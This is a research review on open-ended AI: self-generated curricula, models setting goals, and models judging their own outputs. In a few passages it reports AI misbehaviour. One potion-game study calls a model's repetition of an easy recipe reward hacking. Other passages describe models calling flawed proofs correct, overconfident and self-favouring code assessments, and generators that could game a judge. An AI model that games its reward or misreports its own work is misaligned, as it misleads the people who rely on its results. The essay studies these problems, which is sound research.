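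| Curriculum | 10 marines v. 11 | 3 Stalkers v. 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Numerical scores (better of two versions) | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Language model without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Language model with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

The video method clearly beats every rival only in the middle column. On the first map the video made almost no difference, and on the third the uncertainty ranges for video and random tasks overlap. All these methods used the same default training settings. When Pantè and colleagues used settings that earlier researchers had found by trying about 1,700 combinations for each map, training from scratch beat the video method on two of the three maps and roughly matched it on the other. That search used about 100 times as much practice per map as the whole video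 curriculum.

### Borrowed interest

Over time, these systems have taken over more of the work, but people still supply something important to each of them.

| Method | What the system supplies | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | New behaviours and an archive | The task and the measure of difference |
| MAP-Elites | The best design found in each cell | The features and the performance measure |
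| POET | Courses, trained walkers and transfers | Obstacle types, walking score, difficulty limits and measure of difference |
| Enhanced POET | The same, plus the rankings that distinguish courses | The landscape generator, walking score, difficulty limits and ranking rule |
| OMNI | Judgements of interest and, in the kitchen, tasks and success tests | The simulated world, prompts and, in Crafter, the task list |
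| OMNI-EPIC | Tasks, world code, rewards, success tests and judgements of interest | The physics simulator, robot, prompts and three starting tasks |
| Dreaming in Code | Practice levels, including their goals and some of their rules | The game and its score, starting levels, prompts and learnability formula |
| Visual inspection of policies | The choice of the next task | The game, prompt and list of tasks |

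The last four also rely on the human data that trained their models. A critic can therefore say that the judges in OMNI and OMNI-EPIC only reproduce human judgements of what is interesting. Zhang and colleagues wouldn't deny this, since OMNI stands for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness". The Crafter experiment couldn't have shown that the model's judgement went beyond this, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring and the model did well by agreeing with them.

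Borrowing the standard matters less if it keeps working, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that it would if developers trained a task generator to get high ratings from the judge. They expect that the generator would eventually find tasks that the judge rates highly and people don't. They propose retraining the judge on fresh human opinions as often as necessary, which would make people a permanent part of the system.

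A judge that learned what is interesting from human data may be enough to start with, because the archive changes what it has to assess. Crossing a bridge may be interesting when the archive is empty but dull after 20 bridges, so the same judge can rate the same task differently as the archive grows. POET works in a similar way without a language model. Its difficulty limits stay fixed, but the courses that meet them get harder as the walkers improve. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a judge with a growing archive might work well even on tasks unlike anything in human data, but they leave this for future research. They searched online and found no matches for their system's worlds, but they can't rule out that some resemble worlds in the model's training data.

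So far, the evidence supports the claim about starting. OMNI-EPIC's longest reported run had 200 rounds and no training, while Enhanced POET ran for 60,000 rounds without a language model as judge, but in a much narrower world. A direct test would run OMNI-EPIC for far longer with the same judge and ask people to rate early and late tasks without telling them which were which. If their ratings fell while the model's stayed high, the model's judgement of what is interesting would no longer be a good guide.

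## Whether models can set their own goals

The second premise of the case against generative AI is that a model's goals come from outside. But setting a goal can mean several things. A system may choose a goal from a list, as the StarCraft method did when it picked the next battle. It may generate a goal that nobody listed, as OMNI-EPIC did. Or it may change how it generates goals, like a composer who stops looking for catchier tunes and starts looking for stranger ones. There is good evidence that systems can do the first two, but little evidence that they can do the third.

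### Curiosity and learning progress

Researchers were building programs that choose what to practise long before language models existed. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving programs an internal reward for curiosity. The simplest such reward is prediction error, which sends the program towards whatever it predicts badly. A program rewarded this way could watch television static forever, because static is unpredictable.

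Learning progress avoids the problem by rewarding improvement instead of surprise. If $s_g(t)$ is the agent's recent success rate on goal $g$, its progress over the last $\tau$ steps is

$$LP_g(t)=\left|\,s_g(t)-s_g(t-\tau)\,\right|$$

The absolute value means that a skill the agent is losing also attracts practice. Suppose a robot has three goals and divides its practice in proportion to its progress on each (the numbers are invented):

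| Goal | Success in rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Share of practice after round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 20%, 80%, 100%, 100% | 92% | 44% | 0% |
| Stack five blocks | 0%, 5%, 30%, 70% | 8% | 56% | 100% |
| Lift a block glued to the floor | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The robot drops the first goal once it has mastered it, and doesn't practise the impossible one. Unlike the learnability formula in Dreaming in Code, learning progress also gives no lasting reward for guessing coin tosses, because the success rate stays near 50%. But measured progress is noisy: with 20 guesses per round, luck alone changes the success rate on a coin toss by about 13 percentage points on average from one round to the next. To reduce this noise, programs can average over more attempts. They also usually spend some practice on randomly chosen goals, so that they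 can detect when an impossible goal becomes possible.

Schmidhuber's later version, compression progress, applies the same idea to everything a program has observed. If $L_t(h)$ is the number of bits the program needs to store its observations $h$ using what it knows at time $t$, the reward is

$$r_t=L_{t-1}(h)-L_t(h)$$

Storing 1,000 decimal digits one by one takes about 3,322 bits. A program that discovers that the digits repeat a short pattern might need only 50 bits, so it gets a one-time reward of about 3,270 for the bits saved. Random digits bring no reward beyond chance savings, because they have no pattern to find.

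### Autotelic agents and PowerPlay

Autotelic agents, which generate their own goals, often use learning progress to decide which goals to pursue. A typical agent picks a goal, such as moving a ball to a certain spot, tries to reach it, and scores itself by how close the ball came. It trains on the result and picks another goal. The designer still decides what can be a goal, so an agent whose goals are positions of the ball will never set itself the goal of hiding the ball from a visitor.

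Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, published in 2013, lets the program invent tasks in a much broader sense. It keeps a problem solver and a list of the tasks it can already do, then repeats these steps:

1. Search through pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to the solver, starting with the pairs that take the least computation to find and check.
2. Accept the first pair for which the old solver fails the new task, the changed solver succeeds, and the changed solver can still do everything on the list.
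3. Add the task to the list and start again.

A new task may be an old one done faster, so the program can also improve skills it already has. The second step prevents forgetting, but checking old skills takes longer as the list grows. The step also doesn't test whether a task is worth doing, and the simplest task the solver can't yet do may be trivial.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, observe that in all these approaches an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress. For example, an agent built to seek learning progress can stop playing with blocks, but it can't replace learning progress with a different goal.

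### Language models that write their own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model invent programming exercises and learn by solving them. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output. In the basic case, the model writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program on the input to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct a program from examples of what it does. Python rejects exercises whose programs crash or give different results when run twice.

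The model earns one reward for correct solutions and another for useful exercises. If $\bar r$ is the share of its attempts at an exercise that succeed, the reward for having written that exercise is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This reward is highest for exercises that the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. An exercise solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, compared with 0.5 for four successes and 0.125 for seven.

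Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A coding model with seven billion parameters then improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of standard programming and mathematics tests, while the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only coding tasks. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this stage of training, and the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

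*R-Zero* (2025) describes a similar system for questions that Python can't check. Two copies of one model become a Challenger, which writes mathematics questions, and a Solver, which answers them. The Solver's most common answer to a question counts as correct. The Challenger earns most when exactly half of the Solver's answers agree with that one:

$$r = 1-2\left|s-\tfrac12\right|$$

where $s$ is the share that agree. With eight answers, four in agreement earn 1, seven earn 0.25 and eight earn nothing. The system also subtracts a penalty for repetitive questions.

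It isn't clear that aiming for the middle is generally better. *SPICE* (2025) compares several rewards within one system. The overall score was 40.7 with the Absolute Zero reward, 43.6 with the R-Zero reward and 44.9 with a reward based on how widely the answers varied. But when Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, added a 50% target to Absolute Zero, final accuracy fell by 2%. They also found that the exercises in Absolute Zero got harder during training, as they should. The trained models did better than the originals when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but not when they had many. This suggests that the practice mainly made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

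### When the questions go wrong

R-Zero trains its Solver only on questions where the Solver's answers show a middling level of agreement, which may mean that a question is suitably hard or that it makes no sense. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the questions that R-Zero had written. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, when only 27.6% of those selected for training were valid. The questions had also become repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round, because R-Zero's penalty for repetition compared wording and missed the same problem in different words.

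The Solver's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, but after ten rounds it was 11.6 points below its starting level. To test whether invalid questions contributed to the decline, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions, one with 507 invalid questions and the other with repaired versions of them. The model scored 46.5 after training on the set with invalid questions and 49.9 after training on the repaired set.

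Their own system, R-Quest, was still improving in the tenth round, when it scored 5.75 points above its starting level. Before the loop began, they trained the Solver to recognise invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. During the loop, an unchanging copy of the original model checked for repeated questions. So the system could keep setting itself useful exercises, but only after it had been trained on a stronger model's judgements of which questions were valid.

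Other successors rely on something outside the model throughout. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes agents that use an external search environment to write and answer questions. The task-setter in *Agent0* (2025) earns rewards when the solver is uncertain and uses tools. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that in subjects without a checker, models tend to set clean, familiar tasks, and nobody has a clear measure of task difficulty.

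*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) handles such subjects by training a third model, the Judge, alongside the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger gets a higher reward for tasks on which the Judge gives the Solver low scores. The Judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. For example, the Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer well. This system improved for at least ten rounds, while the rival systems got worse after two. But the Judge started as an existing reward model, and people chose the rules for which answer should win.

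All these systems generate goals that nobody wrote down. Training also changes the model that generates them, so its later goals may be very different from its early ones, but the reward that drives this change stays the same. For example, Absolute Zero's model can write harder and harder exercises of its three types, but it cannot decide that a fourth type would be more useful.

### Six potions

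Absolute Zero and its successors reward a model for setting useful goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested which goals models choose without such a reward. It used a game from an earlier study of 175 people, which concluded that learning progress drives people's choice of goals.

The player is an apprentice alchemist who can make six potions. Each recipe consists of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Some recipes include other potions or share hidden patterns with other recipes, so learning one can help with another. The player first practises each potion twice, then completes 144 trials. In each trial, the player freely chooses a potion, tries a recipe and sees whether the flask fills. In a surprise test at the end, the player has to give all six recipes and two new ones that the player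 can work out from the others. People received no extra money or course credit for learning the recipes.

Five models each completed 50 runs of a text version. One of them, Centaur, was trained on psychology experiments to imitate people. The table gives the averages. Entropy measures how evenly a player spreads choices over the potions. It ranges from 0 for a player who always picks the same one to ln 6, about 1.79, for a player who picks all six equally often.

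| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy while learning | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy in the test of the six recipes | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Share of choices that were two-ingredient potions | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Share of choices that repeated the last potion | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
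| Entropy of choices | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

People failed often while learning and did better in the test. They tried all the potions, and many went back over the recipes in a regular cycle. GPT-5 typically found the recipe for one easy potion and made it repeatedly. Its median accuracy was perfect during learning but 0.17 in the test, which is what a player who knew one of the six recipes would score. Qwen3 behaved similarly.

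The order of the list may explain why Claude chose almost nothing but easy potions in more than half of its runs, which Molinaro and colleagues also describe as a bias. Claude's favourite was the first potion on the list in all 50 runs, whichever potion that was. In the version of the game that the paper prints, four of the six potions are easy ones that need two ingredients, so a player who always took the first potion in a shuffled list would get an easy one about two-thirds of the time, close to Claude's average of 0.62.

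Unlike the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro explored, learned nearly every recipe, and repeated potions about as often as people did. Its choices were still less evenly spread than people's, and its test scores varied far less from run to run.

An important limitation is that GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort. When a prompt told it to reason for up to 100 words before answering, its test accuracy rose to 0.32, but it repeated potions even more often, in 98% of choices. That is still very little reasoning by the standards of late 2026. Molinaro and colleagues later gave GPT-5.4 a medium reasoning setting and had it play on a web page like the one people had used. It repeated its choice 84% of the time, had an entropy of 0.30 and scored 0.18 in the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated recipes that had failed. Minimal reasoning therefore can't be the only cause of narrow choices. But this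 check changed the model, the interface and the reasoning setting at once, and some of the failures may come from trouble using a web page.

The pattern mostly held when acrobatic moves or nonsense words replaced the potions, although Claude learned much better with the acrobatic moves. In a different game about choosing which sea creature to collect, Claude stuck with its first choice in 30 of 40 runs, while Gemini again resembled people. So the narrowness isn't limited to potions, though not all language models show it.

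### Agents with no task

Other researchers have let models choose what to do without giving them a list of options. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory, a way to message the operator, and a prompt saying they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its final note from one cycle became the input to the next.

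In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, designed a variant of an algorithm inspired by ant colonies, analysed it mathematically and wrote a simulation that it could not run. In four runs the agent experimented on itself, for example by predicting its own next action, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs were projects and all the Claude Opus 4.1 runs were philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time.

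The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so it wasn't neutral. Szeider also used low temperatures, which make a model's runs more alike, so three matching runs are weak evidence of a stable preference. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and architecture, and doesn't take them as a sign of self-awareness.

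Cloos and colleagues gave agents a body and much more time. They put 13 copies of Eko, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring for 30 hours each. The island and the agent's context reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes. The agents climbed, built towers, drew patterns with the cubes, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and tested the island's physics. One drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes to avoid repeating itself.

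The agents learned from these activities. Cloos and colleagues later gave them four assigned tasks and compared them with 13 agents new to the island. Eight of the experienced agents and two of the newcomers built more than two five-block towers in an hour. Building that many requires extra cubes, which appear when someone throws the rock hard enough. When the researchers deleted every mention of that trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two. Six agents also found that a block flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. But notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent wrote that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never reached a raised platform.

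Cloos and colleagues gave their agents a file saying that they were naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring. They ran five more agents without that file and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities, which is fairly good evidence that the behaviour didn't depend on being told to be curious. The model matters more, since agents running on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did a much narrower range of things even with the file. None of the agents was entirely unprompted, because they received an automatic message to continue whenever they stopped.

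### Poor goals and no goals

GPT-5 may have had a goal of its own in the potion game, even though its choices were narrow. Someone who keeps replaying the easiest level of a video game is still choosing what to do, even if the choice is a bad one. The prompt explained how to fill the flask and didn't mention a test or ask the player to learn all the recipes. If the aim is to fill flasks, repeating a known recipe is the best strategy. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, which assumes that the real aim was to learn.

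Claude's choices are better evidence that a goal was missing. A player who wants a particular potion should follow it when it moves down the list, but Claude kept choosing whichever potion was listed first. This shows only that Claude had no preference among these potions. Since it makes no difference in this game which potion a player prefers, the result is weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

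Good choices wouldn't show that a model has goals of its own either. A short program that follows learning progress would probably spread its practice sensibly over the potions, and nobody would say it has any. Of the four tests of ownership, the potion game comes closest to testing initiative, but it tests that only weakly because the player is asked to choose on every trial.

The island experiment is more directly relevant to the second premise. If the premise means that somebody has to specify each goal, the experiment refutes it for an agent with memory and a loop that keeps it running. A critic could reply that training gave the model its taste for building towers and drawing patterns. That is probably true, but it only concerns where the taste came from, and people's tastes have outside origins too.

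The critic has a stronger case against the claim that models can revise how they generate goals. The closest example on the island is an agent that celebrated 50 juggling catches in a row, then checked its records and worked out that the catches had happened too fast for the cube to have left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The agent had a reason for changing its standard, but that standard applied to a single game. Cloos and colleagues didn't test whether such experiences also change how an agent chooses its next game.

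## Whether models can judge their own outputs

The juggling agent on the island checked its own record and discarded it. The third premise of the case against generative AI is that the standards for good outputs come from outside the model. Even if a model absorbed standards in training, it could apply them badly to its own work and would then still need an outside evaluator.

Judging an output can mean checking whether it is correct, comparing its quality with that of other outputs, or recognising its promise. Correctness has a definite answer, at least in mathematics, where a reader can check each step of a proof. Ranking two correct proofs takes a standard of quality. Recognising that a proof's method is promising means valuing it for results that don't exist yet, as with the stepping stones in novelty search. Models have become fairly good at checking correctness, but the evidence on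 quality is mixed, and there is little direct evidence on promise.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes a minute. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to the time search takes. Anything that can check answers can also produce them by testing candidates until one passes. Whether there is always a way to avoid the search is the P versus NP question.

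The gap is only useful if the checker is good. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of ten attempts. With a perfect checker, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of finding a right answer. If the checker instead accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, then out of 100 attempts it accepts nine right answers and 18 wrong ones. Only a third of what it accepts is right, and more attempts don't improve that share. In creative work every checker is approximate, so selection raises the expected quality without guaranteeing it.

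Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Kazakhstan can't check an answer from memory. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test of the model Qwen-2 that found no gap between producing and checking answers to factual questions, though the paper disputes that this is always the case. Producing can be easier when the output has few requirements to meet. As *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) points out, a program can write grammatical nonsense by applying grammar rules at random, but writing a sentence with a particular meaning can be as hard as analysing one.

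Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested how well models check olympiad mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and experts spent over 500 hours marking their 1,860 steps, of which 58% were correct. The researchers then had 29 models mark the same steps. Each model's score was the average of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it caught, so guessing earns 50%. GPT-5 scored 87%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54%. The weak checkers scored low because they accepted nearly every step.

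When the three models marked their own solutions, they usually marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking a proof tends to be easier than writing one. The comparison is biased towards checking, because random guessing would mark about half the steps correctly but couldn't produce a proof. Still, the models caught some of their own errors, since a model that accepted every step would be right only about the steps it had written correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but Gemini's errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch, so they may have been subtle.

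### Correcting mistakes without help

A model that can find its errors should be able to fix some of them, but early results were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that asking a model to reconsider its reasoning without outside feedback could make its answers worse.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows why the outcome varies. A second attempt repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

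$$\Delta=(1-a)\,r-a\,h$$

Llama 3.1 8B initially answered 17% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. Revision corrected 35% of its errors and made 19% of its right answers wrong, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. The larger Llama 3.1 70B initially answered 89% of a set of yes/no reading questions correctly. Revision also corrected 35% of its errors and made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had far more right answers than errors. At the 70B model's rates, revision improves accuracy only when the initial accuracy is below about 87%.

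Zhang tested 29 models with downloadable weights on three sets of questions. Having the models always revise their answers lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and question set, so the 2023 finding still holds in many cases but not in general. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that even models given good outside feedback over several rounds stop short of the accuracy they should reach.

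Sometimes a model could fix an error but doesn't. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error appeared to be the model's own. Appending the word "Wait" to the faulty answer removed most of this difference. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it. Examples made by reasoning models contain many such corrections.

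These errors were planted, and some were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui also took real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught only 4% to 11% of them, so a failure to notice errors specifically in their own text explains at most a small part of their real failures. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that models often did repair errors planted in their own reasoning. The two papers disagree about how often models make such repairs, but both conclude that models are more able to correct themselves than they usually show.

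Training can bring much of that ability out. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed that their proof-writing model tended to declare its proofs correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. They had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained the checker to predict the scores. A further model checked that the flaws it reported were real. Then they trained the proof writer to produce a proof followed by an assessment of it. If $s$ is the checker's score for the proof, $s'$ the writer's own score and $m$ the quality of the written assessment, the reward for a properly formatted answer is

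$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

A worthless proof scores 0 if the writer calls it perfect and 0.24 if the writer describes its flaws accurately. A perfect proof that the writer recognises as perfect scores 1. The writer therefore scores higher by admitting errors, and higher still by fixing them first.

After this training, the model's proofs improved steadily as it was given more rounds to revise them. The proofs it chose as the best of its 32 attempts at a problem scored well above the average. With much more computation, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. By the last two rounds of training, automatic labels had replaced the experts' scores. The model now judges proofs itself, using a standard that began as the experts' marking scheme.

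### Confidence and favouritism

Mathematics is a favourable case because a careful reader can check a proof line by line, whereas a program may look right and still fail when someone runs it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then read each code change, without being able to run it, and estimated the probability that it worked.

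| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | Chance of rating a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

The last column matters most for a search, because a judge that is 40 points too confident about everything can still pick the best candidate if it ranks them correctly. These judges ranked only slightly better than chance. They did slightly better before seeing any solution, at 62%, 53% and 64%, perhaps because a plausible-looking change raised their confidence, though the differences could be due to chance. Asking the agents to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. It also seemed to improve the ranking for Gemini and Claude, while GPT lowered all its estimates by about the same amount. Newer models are overconfident too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their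 success on computer tasks before starting, and the predictions were 13 to 41 points too high.

A model may also favour its own work. GPT-5.2-Codex gave estimates 23 points higher for its own changes than for another model's, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than Gemini's own. *UDA* (2025) found a similar spread on general questions. Relative to other judges, some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90%, and others underrated theirs by as much as 38%. Part of the difference may be deserved, because a strong model's answers are often better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes attempts to separate bias from real differences in quality by using tasks with known answers.

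When the same model writes and judges every candidate, a preference for its own work over that of others doesn't affect which candidates it selects, but a preference for familiar text would. *Who Judges Matters* also cites research linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model. If a judge prefers text that it finds predictable, it will tend to reject the surprising candidates that an open-ended search needs.

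### What a perfect checker leaves out

Checking is a nearly solved problem in formal mathematics, because proof-checking software accepts a proof exactly when every step follows. But Li, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flood and Harvest* that such software also accepts worthless theorems. They wrote a short program that produced a correct identity combining the golden ratio, the Riemann zeta function and several other famous objects, but the identity amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

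Their theory divides statements into false, trivial and valuable ones. A generator receives a growing list of valuable theorems, the literature, and can use a perfect checker to test whether any statement is valid. It has to work out which other theorems are valuable. Two mathematical communities could accept the same proofs but value different theorems. The checker would return identical results for both, so however often the generator used it, only examples of what people value could show which community it was producing theorems for.

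They also prove that a generator can't guarantee to cover most of the valuable theorems without continuing to produce trivial ones. Suppose the literature records a fraction $\alpha$ of all valuable theorems. In the family of cases they analyse, a generator that produces only finitely many trivial theorems can guarantee to cover at most $\alpha/2$ of the valuable ones, while one that never stops producing trivial theorems can reach $1-\alpha/2$. If $\alpha$ is 20%, the limits are 10% and 90%. The trivial theorems can become ever rarer, for example 1,000 in the first million outputs. These results describe worst cases over infinite time and don't predict how a real system will perform, but the argument about the two communities applies to any system that has only a correctness checker. Premise 3 is therefore partly right about value, because the information has to come from somewhere other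 than the proofs.

### Judging novelty and research ideas

Novelty is partly a matter of fact, since a research question either has an answer in the literature or doesn't. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) took 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the tested models' training, and hid the papers from the models' searches. When asked for a plain yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so clearly only 8% of the time, and usually described related work as having already answered most of the question. The gap between yes-or-no and ordinary answers was at least 30 percentage points for each of the other five leading systems.

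A model that always answered "unstudied" would also have done well on those 40 questions. But the six systems were 89% to 99% accurate on another set that mixed studied and unstudied questions, so they could tell the difference. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately and had larger gaps. As a remedy, Zyskind built the answer from the model's separate judgement and its checks of the cited papers, which raised Astra's clear answers from 8% to 95%. For this task, how developers use a model's judgement can matter more than its accuracy.

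*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models grading the novelty of ideas on a five-point scale avoided the extremes, mostly giving 3s and 4s and rarely calling an idea "not novel". The models in Zyskind also avoided a blunt verdict, although the two findings seem to contradict each other.

Judging whether an idea is worth pursuing is harder. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. *TASTE* keeps 92 pairs of proposals with a clear and confident difference in score, and estimates that other researchers agree with the preference 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, the best result of any model, and nearly all the models were statistically close to guessing.

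The human judgements used as the standard are also unreliable. Estimated agreement among researchers was only 53% before the discussions and filtering, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimates that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objects that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

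Models can learn more of this judgement from examples. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models (eight billion parameters) trained on past comparisons beat frontier models at predicting which of two ideas would work better. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a judge on citations, and its judgement carried over to later years and unfamiliar fields. Both judges learned from records of outcomes in human research, so under the ownership tests they hold the standard but didn't originate it. A judge trained on citations may also undervalue work that other researchers would be slow to appreciate.

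Researchers can also study a model's taste by looking at what it proposes. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four research fields up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared how well the proposals matched papers people published in 2026 with how well those papers matched one another. On ideas, the proposals reached 18% of the human level. They were much more likely to share a paper's problem than its method.

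Reviewers' scores count against the idea that a low match means the models had good ideas nobody else had thought of. Eleven reviewers scored 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. On expected success, the proposals averaged 50 out of 100 and the papers 71. Proposals that matched no paper scored 26 points below the papers, and those that matched one scored 15 points below.

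But the papers had an advantage, because their authors had already done the work and presumably dropped many ideas that failed. The reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-written, so the blinding worked poorly. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings, so matching isn't a measure of quality. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

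### How people bred pictures on Picbreeder

Expected success is still a guess about one project, and open-ended search also depends on keeping things that lead to results nobody had in mind. The best-known human example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor picked one or more they liked, and the site made 15 new ones by randomly changing and combining those. Visitors could publish the result, and anyone could continue from it.

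A small neural network draws each picture. For every point, it takes the horizontal position $x$, the vertical position $y$ and the distance $r$ from the centre, and computes a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Changing a connection changes the whole picture, so a mutation can stretch a shape or turn it into something quite different. The NEAT algorithm, which also evolved the robots in the deceptive maze, makes these mutations.

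Researchers have a record of 9,758 pictures published on the site Picbreeder, and of their ancestors. One line of descent runs from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. The person who published the face could not have known it would lead to a car. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes an experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley made some of the site's best pictures, including a skull and a butterfly, explicit targets, and the same algorithm failed to find them again. Picbreeder's users found good stepping stones without predicting where they led, by keeping pictures that interested them for their own sake.

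### Picbreeder without people

For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the site with vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, in place of its users. In each session, an agent sees 100 pictures from the shared archive, including the top-rated, the newest and some random ones. It continues from one of them or starts afresh, chooses parents from 15 pictures at a time over 20 generations, then publishes a picture with a title. Separate copies of the model rate the archive's pictures from 1 to 5. Each experiment had six runs of 2,000 sessions, each with a different random seed. The default model was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

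They compared the archives on three measures, with higher scores being better on each. Semantic recall measures how well the closest picture in the archive fits each of 1,824 names of common things, according to a model that compares pictures with words. Visual coverage measures how far the rest of the archive spreads around 100 pictures chosen to be as different as possible. Semantic coverage does the same with one-sentence captions.

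| | People | Default model | Model with 1,000 personas | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic recall | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Visual coverage | 0.681 | 0.614 | 0.665 | 0.612 |
| Semantic coverage | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.734 | 0.692 |

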